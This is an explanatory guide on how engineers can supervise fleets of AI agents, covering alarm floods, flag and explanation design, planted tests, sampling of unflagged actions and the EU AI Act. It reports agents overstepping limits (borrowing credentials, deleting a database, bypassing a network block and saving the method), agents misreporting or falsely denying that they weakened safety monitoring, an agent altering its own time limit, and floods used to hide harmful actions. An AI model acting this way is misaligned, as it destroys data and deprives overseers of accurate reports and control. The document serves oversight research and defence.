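An alarm flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two figures keeps a flood from starting and ending repeatedly when the rate moves between nine and eleven. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* mentions a study that found no effect on operators below ten alarms in ten minutes, which is some evidence for the threshold. The IChemE Safety Centre sets a target of less than 1% of the time in flood, or 24 minutes in a forty-hour week, and rates more than 2.5%, or one hour, as poor.

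The threshold of ten flags in ten minutes needs adjusting for agents, because an engineer who gets sixty requests an hour would often cross it on an ordinary day. If a classifier leaves the engineer four decisions an hour, that threshold is fifteen times the normal rate, and crossing it clearly deserves a response.

The system should count flags before it groups them. The login outage produces only four entries after grouping, so a count of entries would never reach the threshold. The flood is over when the rate has fallen below five and someone has confirmed that the cause is gone. The second condition is needed because pausing all forty agents would stop the flags immediately, but the login service would still be down.

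Someone can also provoke a flood on purpose to hide a harmful action among the flags.

### What to do during a flood

Control rooms prepare for emergencies, and a company with a large fleet can do the same. The procedure for the login outage might look like this.

1. Hold all irreversible actions across the fleet. This has to happen automatically, because a person may be too slow. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credential problem, used an access token intended for something else and deleted an entire database with its backups within seconds.
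2. Stop the three agents that tried other credentials and disable those credentials. An instruction to the agents isn't enough, since they have already ignored one limit on their access.
3. Pause the other agents, or make them wait longer between attempts. Those doing work that doesn't need the login service can continue.
4. Call a second person. One can investigate the three exceptions while the other deals with the outage. It is better to call too early, because a newcomer needs time to understand the situation.
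5. Keep one overview that both people use, which the operators at Milford Haven lacked. It should show what each agent is doing, which actions are on hold and who is handling each exception.
6. Copy the flags, the agents' logs and the login service's records to a place the agents can't edit, before anyone restarts anything.
7. Restart a few agents at a time once the service is working. If all forty log in at once, they may overload it again.

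The copy of the logs should include any notes the agents keep for later sessions. In one run that Jha and colleagues describe, an agent got around a network block and saved working instructions for doing so in its permanent memory. Its final report mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions. If the engineer restarted such an agent without checking its memory, the agent could use the same method again.

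### What pausing costs

Pausing forty agents for thirty minutes loses up to twenty agent-hours. At an invented value of $10 per agent-hour, the pause costs at most $200. It costs less in this example because most of the agents couldn't log in anyway. If one of them might otherwise do $50,000 of damage, the pause is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of that damage by more than 0.4 percentage points.

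Pausing an agent partway through a task can cost far more than the lost time. If repairing a half-moved database costs $2,000, the pause has to lower the chance of damage by at least 4.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. An agent that has emailed 600 of 1,000 customers may start over and send those 600 the same message twice. The company should therefore decide before each task starts where the agent can safely stop. During a flood, an agent editing code can stop at once, because its files will still be there. An agent moving a database should finish the current batch or undo it, with someone watching.

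Stopping only agents that have been struggling for a long time is an imperfect way to avoid the choice. Jha and colleagues found that runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than other runs that met an error, so a limit on the number of steps could prevent some of the harm. But their preliminary analysis showed that such a limit also stopped many agents from finishing their tasks. In the outage, it would also come too late for an agent that tried a colleague's password on its second attempt.

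An agent may also restart with wrong information about what it is permitted to do. During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary it writes for itself, and it may resume from that summary after a pause. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) compared such summaries with a separate record of the agent's permissions. Between 1.2% and 2.4% contained a restriction nobody had imposed, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an authorisation nobody had given. The true shares could be higher, because the researchers checked only summaries picked out by an automatic rule.

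An invented restriction mostly wastes time, but an invented authorisation could let an agent delete the table the engineer had refused to let it touch. If all forty agents resumed from their own summaries, the chance that at least one would have an invented authorisation would be between 4% and 41%, assuming the errors are independent. The company should keep its own list of permissions and give each agent a fresh copy when it restarts.

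## Deciding how much each explanation should say

Grouping and ranking help the engineer choose which flag to open, but the explanation inside it can still be too long to use. A shorter explanation takes less time to read but may leave out a detail that would have changed the decision. Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from earlier research on people supervising groups of drones. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also tested explanations from language models and agents.

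### Shorter explanations for groups of drones

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied drones that search for people in emergencies. A drone might fly lower and slower after detecting mist, or start following something its software had identified as a person. In the first design, each change opened a box on the operator's screen showing the drone's action, the reason for it and details such as the new speed and altitude. Twenty-six students from a course on drone software watched recordings of simulated missions. When several events happened at once, 83% could not understand or check all of them.

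The researchers then combined each event and the drone's response in a short label beside the drone on the map. They moved the evidence, including frames from the drone's camera, into the explanation box so that operators didn't have to look for it elsewhere. The box now opened only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a set level. Otherwise, the operator saw just the label and a coloured border around the drone's status panel. If a drone needed someone to take manual control, an icon blinked.

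In a test of the new design, 78 novices recruited online each watched one of five 90-second recordings, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two of the recordings, one drone reported mist at the same time as another reported a person. One of these recordings showed only the short labels, and the other showed the full boxes. With the labels, 64% of the novices understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% with the boxes. But each recording had only about sixteen novices on average, so the gap amounts to two or three people. The short labels also did not make the work feel easier. The median score on a standard workload questionnaire was 86 with the labels and 84.5 with the boxes.

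Participants could correctly report about four details on average, no matter how many events they had seen. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore recommend limiting these explanations to four critical pieces of information. An engineer can reread a flag, so a written explanation could probably contain a little more, but the most important facts should still come first.

Research on delivery drones gives some support for filtering. *Human-agent Explainability* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 27 students watched a simulation with no explanations, full explanations or filtered ones. Students who received either kind of explanation gave their understanding a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who received none. The comparison between full and filtered explanations had only eight students in each group, and the difference on one question about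 understanding fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

*The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment by the same team, which divided 90 people into three groups. The first group saw only messages above a fixed priority. The second had a filter that adapted to how complicated the scene was. The third had the same adaptive filter and also received contrastive explanations, which give the reason for doing one thing instead of another. For example, a drone might report that it flew past a nearby package because it needed to recharge.

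Afterwards, participants estimated how many unexpected problems had occurred. There were 12, and the groups' average estimates were 3.3, 6.1 and 7.9. Better filtering seems to have helped, but even the best group's estimate was about a third too low. The estimates also don't show which problems people noticed. On the questions about understanding, adding contrastive explanations to the adaptive filter made no significant difference. None of the versions significantly increased trust, but that is a fault only if people trusted the drones too little to begin with.

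### When the drone is confident but wrong

Hiding details when a drone is confident is safe only if confident drones are usually right. In one of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's recordings, a drone mistook an object for a person and followed it. Because the drone was confident, the full explanation stayed hidden. Five of the seven experienced participants believed there was a person. Most of the novices knew what the drone was doing, but on average they got only 23% of the details of the situation right, compared with 62.5% when a single drone correctly detected mist.

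Fuller explanations might not have helped. In both recordings with reports of mist and a person, the reported mist wasn't there. Novices got 39.5% of the details right with short labels and 32% with full boxes. They also had less time to check. When there was only one event, more than 80% looked at the drone's video or wanted to, but in these two recordings, only about 20% watched both drones' videos. Several people who saw the mistaken identification also complained that objects in the video were hard to recognise.

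Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment can't establish their conclusion that explanations made automation bias worse, because it had no recordings without explanations for comparison. It does show that a confident machine can mislead experienced people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that language models are often overconfident too, particularly on specialised tasks.

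The amount of evidence in an agent's flag should therefore depend mainly on the harm a mistake could cause. An agent that wants to delete a customer table should have to supply evidence even if it reports being 99% certain. If an agent is unsure which of two harmless file names to use, a one-line question is enough.

### Full explanations for learning, short ones for deciding

More explanation can help people learn how a system works but make their next decision harder. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 people without AI training to predict an AI's moves in a simple strategy game. After each prediction, one group saw maps of what had most influenced the AI, another saw bar charts of the AI's estimates of the points each possible move would gain or lose, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

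People who saw both the maps and the charts described the AI's decision-making significantly better than people who saw neither. But at three of the fourteen decision points, they made the worst predictions, while the people without explanations made the best. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision point, using both explanations added more time than the maps and charts did separately.

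The detail still helped some people find a flaw in the AI's estimates. The AI predicted penalties for attacking its own side, even though it avoided such attacks whenever it could. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bar charts. An engineer could study full explanations when first using a new agent, then switch to short ones for routine decisions.

Supervisors can also ask for details when they need them. In *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 22 people reviewed plans assigning seven tasks to four rescue robots. They could ask why a robot did not have a particular task, and the system compared its plan with their alternative. Half of the participants saw the most important differences and the robots' relevant abilities, while the other half saw a table of changes in timing.

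People with the selective explanations corrected 63% of the errors the researchers had put into the robot and task data, compared with 30% for those with the table. But they were no better at judging whether the final plan was correct. They were right only 18% of the time, compared with 23% for the other group. Details on request seem to help people fix a problem they already suspect, but not recognise that a problem remains.

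The questions people ask also depend on whether they are looking at one machine or a group. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 specialists how they would investigate a group of rescue drones that had stopped unexpectedly or missed casualties. Their most common questions were about agreement within the group, such as how many drones had detected a casualty. If forty drones each gave a separate explanation, the operator would have to count the detections. However, the specialists were mostly researchers diagnosing a failure, and an operator in the middle of a rescue might ask different questions.

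### Explanations that lead people to accept errors

Even a short explanation can persuade someone to accept a wrong answer. Palod and colleagues gave 125 people eight difficult exam problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves, and they earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each person saw one of five kinds of explanation.

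| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Seeing an argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. However, each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the difference was about six answers. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

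*Confirmation bias* (2025) provides further evidence for showing both sides. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw a model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. But there was no evidence that people who consulted the model did better than the model alone.

Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment could not check the answers, but a supervisor often has records to check against. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. A link to the database's query log may therefore help the engineer more than another paragraph of argument.

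Agents add another difficulty because the person has to judge a long series of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve people. In the first, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Most participants found the agent's record of its steps too long or repetitive.

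In the second study, participants used three shorter formats: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative.

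People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and compared prices without showing that it guessed one of them. The checklist was better at revealing assumptions, but it took nearly nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half for the other formats.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's record and compared this design with the ordinary record. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 without it. Overall accuracy did not differ meaningfully, at 77% with the new design and 73% without it. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it.

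Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this false confidence. The checklist showed a tick whenever the agent recorded a requirement as complete, even if the record was wrong. A tick should instead come from a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own record.

### Why an agent's own account can be wrong

An agent can be wrong about why it did something. The explanation a language model writes may not describe the calculation that produced its decision. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't need to make sense for its answer to be correct. For example, an agent might propose deleting a table because its old date fields are difficult to convert, but explain only that nothing uses the table, which could be true without being the real cause.

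An agent's account of what it did can also be false. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, an agent recorded that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

Outside records can expose a false claim about an action, but there may be no record of the agent's reason. The supervisor should therefore judge the deletion by whether anything uses the table, not by how convincing the agent's stated reason sounds.

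A correct result can also hide a mistake. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. For example, Sakana AI set time limits on experiments run by its research agent. When an experiment ran too long, the agent tried to change the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

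Passi and Singh observed a less obvious case in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's test. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had produced the result.

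Reading everything the agent did is rarely practical. In another example from Passi and Singh, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log contained 7,230 words, about 29 minutes of reading. Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that people should see the cues that help them recognise a problem in time to act.

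One researcher in the laboratory did a quick check of this kind by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has already gone wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if an agent shifted every label by one video frame. Similarly, counting database rows before and after a move would reveal missing customers, but not customers with the wrong birthdays.

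### Turning a 200-word report into a flag

Suppose the agent moving the customer database sends this invented report, which is exactly 200 words long.

> I have copied 47 of the customer database's 48 tables to the new format and verified them. The remaining table, customers_old, appears to be left over from an earlier system. I searched the whole codebase and found no references to it, and the database's query log shows no activity on it in the past 30 days. Its columns largely duplicate those of the current customer table, so keeping it would add complexity and storage costs without any clear benefit. I considered copying it anyway, but I would have to convert several outdated date fields, which could introduce errors. I therefore believe the safest and cleanest approach is to delete the table before completing the move. This follows good practice for database migrations and will make the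 new system easier to maintain. All my tests have passed, and I'm confident that the deletion will not affect any running service. May I delete the table, run the tests again and finish the remaining steps?

The engineer could receive this flag instead.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete customers_old (212,000 rows) from the live database |
| Agent's reason | Nothing uses it |
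| Evidence | No queries in the past 30 days (query log); no references in the company's code |
| Not checked | Jobs that run less than once a month; programs outside the company's code |
| Consequence | No backup includes this table |
| Deadline | None; only this agent is waiting |
| Choices | Keep the table; make it unreadable for 100 days, then ask again; delete it now |
| On request | Exact command, query log, agent's full report |

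The flag has about 85 words and takes 20 seconds to read, compared with 48 seconds for the report. For the 21 requests an hour that fit the engineer's load budget, the flag would save nearly ten of the 42 minutes, which the engineer could spend checking the evidence.

Only the reason should come from the agent. A separate program can read the action from the exact command, search the query log and find out whether a backup exists. The company can write a standard list of things to check before deleting data, and the program can show any that nobody has checked. In this case, the shorter flag includes the most important fact missing from the 200-word report, which never mentioned backups.

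*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which tests how well language models review agents' work, scores evidence on whether it is valid, direct and sufficient. The flag leaves out the agent's successful tests because, although they may be valid, they are not direct evidence that nobody needs the table. The query log is direct evidence, but thirty days of it are not sufficient, because a quarterly report that uses the table might not have run in that time.

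The choices also matter, because some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted an option besides accepting or refusing. One such option could be to make the table unreadable for 100 days, which would cover a full quarter. If a quarterly report needs the table, the report will fail and someone can restore access. That could be inconvenient, but much better than losing the data.

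This format is inferred from the experiments, but none of them tested it. Its neat rows could make the engineer too confident, as the green ticks may have done. A company that adopts the format should compare how many errors people catch with the short flag and with the full report.

### When a short flag hides the doubtful step

A critic could object that someone has to choose what to leave out, and may leave out the detail that matters. With the fruit flies, a short flag might have correctly listed the two average speeds as within the expected range, and the engineer would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had used only one fly.

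A doubtful step can also be easy to miss in a longer report. The 200-word report mentions the thirty-day limit halfway through, among several reassurances, while the short flag puts the gap on its own line. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies valued seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find.

That line is useful only if somebody has thought of the right check. The agent may not recognise its own doubtful step, so people who know the work need to decide what every flag must include. For the laboratory's task, this could be the number of flies behind each average, since a supervisor shown a "1" would have seen the mistake immediately.

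Some errors won't be on anyone's list, and few people will open the full record if the flag gives them no reason for suspicion. The company could have someone read a random record each day and add a check for each mistake they find. This would find common mistakes faster than rare ones. If 2% of records contained a hidden mistake and the reader always recognised it, finding the first one would take fifty working days on average.

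When an action is permanent, the company can't wait fifty days to discover what the flag left out. If nobody can identify a few facts that would show whether the action is safe, a short flag is the wrong format. The engineer should then either set aside time to examine the full record, choose a reversible action instead, or refuse.

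## Testing whether the supervisor still catches errors

A company can limit the number of agents, rank the flags and shorten the explanations, and still not know whether the engineer would refuse a dangerous request. Past approvals are little help, because an approval looks the same in the log whether the engineer spent ten minutes checking or clicked without reading.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that meaningful human control requires more than the authority to approve. The person must also understand how the system makes decisions and be able to intervene, and their choice must change the outcome. A company can check some of this directly by asking a supervisor what a particular agent is doing, or by looking up whether agents stopped after a refusal or did the same thing another way.

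Several other measures reveal more than a count of approvals.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted tests caught | Share of imitation dangers that the supervisor refuses | The tests may be easier than real dangers |
| Detection under load | The same share, split by queue length and time on shift | Each group may contain very few tests |
| Decision time | Share of decisions made faster than anyone could read the text | An open window doesn't prove that anyone read it |
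| Refusals that proved right | Share of refusals that a second person agrees with | It leaves out the dangers that the supervisor approved |
| Flags never opened | Share of flags at each priority still unopened at the end of the day | Opening a flag takes only a click |
| Time in flood | Share of working time spent in an alarm flood | A less sensitive monitor lowers it without making anyone safer |

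Decision time is the easiest measure to collect. A 100-word explanation takes 24 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, and someone who reads twice as fast still needs 12. If the engineer answers forty of sixty such requests in under 12 seconds, they can't have read those forty explanations in full. That may be fine for installing a familiar package, but not for deleting a table. Long decision times are weaker evidence, since the engineer may have been away from the screen.

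Conklin and colleagues also propose measuring how much a reviewer catches per unit of capacity. This is useful for planning but risky as a target. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 dangers in one hour scores 10 per hour, while one who catches 16 of the 20 in four hours scores only 4, despite missing 4 dangers instead of 10. They list the miss rate as a separate measure, and a company should always look at the two together.

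### Running a programme of planted tests

A planted test is a harmless imitation of a dangerous case, put among real flags to see whether the reviewer catches it. The substituted commands in Anthropic's experiment were planted tests, and a company can copy the method.

Supervisors should know that tests happen but not when, and someone else should choose the tests. The system should reveal each test right after the supervisor decides, or the supervisor may spend an hour investigating an attack that never happened. It should also keep the tests out of any record that agents can read. An agent that finds a forbidden deletion marked as approved might copy it, as Vaid's agents copied an accepted cheat.

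Some of the tests should be harmless requests that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Otherwise a supervisor who refused everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose the engineer gets five tests a week that each contain a danger, and catches 14 of 20 in four weeks. That is a 70% catch rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 46% to 88%. The engineer may be missing more than half of such dangers or only one in eight.

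| Tests | Caught | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 46% to 88% |
| 50 | 35 | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many tests. At five a week, 200 tests would take forty weeks, and by then the agents and their work would probably have changed.

Airports already run a programme like this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag. Screeners who detect it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend further training.

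With 20 tests a month, a pass mark would often misjudge supervisors. Suppose a company retrains anyone who catches 10 or fewer errors. A supervisor with a steady true catch rate of 70% would fail about 5% of the time. Among ten such supervisors, the chance of at least one failing in a given month would be 39%. A supervisor whose true rate had dropped to 50% would still pass 41% of the time.

Ten supervisors together would take 200 tests in four weeks, which would give a much better estimate of the average share of errors they catch, though not of any one person's share. The company could also compare short queues with long ones. It would need about 90 tests at each queue length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of errors caught. Ten supervisors could complete these in a month if the tests were split evenly between the two queue lengths, while one would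 need 36 weeks. These calculations treat every test as independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger when the same few people take many tests.

An overall score can also hide a weakness with one type of error. If the engineer caught the error in all 12 tests about deleted tables but in only 2 of 8 about borrowed credentials, the overall score would still be 14 of 20. Eight tests are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap that large is worth investigating.

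### Why people miss rare dangers

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment to examine it, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This differs from the cry-wolf effect because people do search but still miss the target.

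People may miss rare targets because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find and so give up sooner, or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason for missing rare ones.

The effect also appears among professionals. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though some of those misses must have had other causes, such as hard-to-read images. Most of this research also concerns finding a shape in a picture, which differs from judging a command. But Sawyer and Hancock found a similar effect with phishing emails, so it would be unwise to assume that supervisors of agents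 are immune.

Many obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried several, including making people respond more slowly, which casts doubt on approval buttons that unlock only after ten seconds. Other researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at, and that didn't help either. Wolfe and colleagues did get people to miss fewer targets by adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. But according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this also increased false alarms.

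Becker and colleagues studied whether scattered tests would work as well as bursts. Students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the 250 ordinary trials contained one. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T, with feedback, made students better at finding the Ts in the ordinary trials without significantly increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible target letters, people improved only at finding letters that appeared in the added trials.

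With the added trials, people found 75.6% of the ordinary targets, compared with 68.0% without them. Eye tracking showed that they didn't look at significantly more shapes, but they looked first at those resembling the target they had seen most often. Becker and colleagues concluded that the added trials worked mainly by making targets seem more common.

Planted tests therefore change the performance they measure. At four decisions an hour, the engineer makes 640 in four weeks. If one of those is truly dangerous, adding 20 tests raises the dangerous share from 0.16% to about 3.2%. The engineer scored 14 out of 20 while seeing dangerous decisions about twenty times as often as before. A colleague who gets no tests may do worse, and so may the same engineer after the programme ends.

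This is a good reason to keep the programme running. At ten minutes a test, it would take about 2% of the engineer's working time. But nobody knows whether so few tests would improve detection much. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the added trials raised the share of trials with targets from 10% to 25%. Matching that increase would take far more tests than most companies could run.

The tests also need variety. If they all involve deleted tables, the engineer may learn to look for deletions and overlook an agent that signs in as a colleague. The company could base new tests on real incidents and score the engineer the first time each kind appears. That first score is probably the best available guide to how the engineer would handle a danger nobody had thought to test.

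### Sampling the actions that nobody flagged

Planted tests show how the supervisor handles flags. To find out what the monitor misses, someone has to review a random sample of unflagged actions.

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 of them and finds no problem. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit for the true rate:

Upper limit = 3 ÷ number of actions checked

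If a sample of 300 actions contains no bad ones, the upper limit on the rate of bad actions is 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 good actions in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is even lower. But the rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean almost 100 bad actions a day in a fleet that takes 10,000.

The strict monitor in the earlier example left three dangerous actions among 9,973 unflagged ones. A random sample of 300 would miss all three about 91% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the reviewer would have to check 3,000 actions and find no problems, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. It is more practical to review every unflagged action that can't be undone and sample the rest, although a clean sample is then evidence only about the group it came from.

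The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every problem. If they recognise only 70%, the limit for 300 clean actions rises from 1% to about 1.4%. Reviewers of unflagged actions are especially prone to the low-prevalence effect, because almost everything they see is harmless. The company should plant tests in this sample too.

A search can also leave out the records that matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. But it missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts only while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

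Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each incident had been a single transcript, a random sample of 300 would have had about one chance in 400,000 of including any of them. Random sampling can estimate how common ordinary mistakes are, but finding incidents this rare requires a targeted search.

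### Keeping the skill to judge

A supervisor may also miss a danger because they no longer know the work well enough to recognise it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, the operator gets less practice and loses track of the process, yet still has to take over when the machine fails, which is often when the job is hardest.

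*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites recent studies linking regular AI use to weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to spot abnormalities. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, but this does not show that an engineer would approve a bad database move. A more relevant finding is that experienced developers relied too much on agents when they worked in an unfamiliar programming language. Newcomers who have always used agents may never learn to spot errors themselves.

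Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate people through the job, train them to notice their own fatigue and give them ways to maintain their skills. The engineer could move a small database by hand once a month, and occasionally rehearse stopping the fleet and restoring a backup. Four hours of practice would take 2.5% of a 160-hour month. The paper doesn't test how much practice is enough, so a company would have to learn that from its own results.

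Practice will help only if lack of skill is the problem. One way to check is to show the engineer the missed test again the next morning, when no other work is waiting. If the engineer spots the danger at once, they probably missed it the first time through inattention or lack of time. If they still see nothing wrong, they may need training, or the flag may have left out the necessary evidence.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

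Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

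The article applies only to certain uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. An agent that fixes bugs normally wouldn't be covered, but one that ranks job applicants probably would.

These rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

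Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment left the oversight duties unchanged. Raposo (2026) criticizes the whole package in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and arguing that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Technical standards could eventually supply some of this detail, and the law presumes that a company following the official ones meets the requirements they cover. By October 2026, only one official standard had appeared, on quality management. A company preparing for 2027 therefore has to decide for itself what counts as effective oversight. Results from planted tests would be much better evidence than a log of approvals, but a regulator might not accept them.

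### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

A company that tests its own supervision has an interest in good results, so an outside opinion is valuable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that the company's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It concludes that the risk is low, and an appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the agents its staff use.

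Very little of those agents' work reaches a person. According to a summary by the blog ai.rud.is (2026), an automated monitor covers roughly half of the text that the agents process. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 records a week to human researchers. The researchers can comfortably review that many, but they depend entirely on these filters to select the right ones.

For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that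 Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Likewise, if the engineer's twenty agents go a year without a serious incident, the engineer may be catching the dangerous requests, or the agents may rarely be making any. More capable agents could end that record even if the engineer's performance stays the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions during that process.

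Trying to get past the monitoring gives more direct evidence than reading about it. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A smaller company could have someone from another team spend a day trying to get a harmless imitation of a dangerous action past both the monitor and the supervisor.

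### When to cut the fleet or add a supervisor

A company should decide in advance which test results will lead it to change the arrangement, because agreeing on them is harder during a busy month. These signs would be a reasonable start, though no study has established exact thresholds.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The supervisor catches clearly fewer tests when the queue is long | Run fewer agents, so that the queue stays short |
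| Utilisation stays above 70% for several weeks | Run fewer agents or add a supervisor |
| Floods take up more than an hour of a forty-hour week | Fix the common causes, and have a second person on call |
| High-priority flags are still unopened at the end of the day | Pause some agents now, and add a supervisor if it happens again |
| The supervisor can't say what several of the agents are doing | Give that person fewer agents |
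| The supervisor catches few tests even when the queue is short | Improve the evidence, train the supervisor or use an automated check |

Cutting the fleet wouldn't solve the problem in the last row. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

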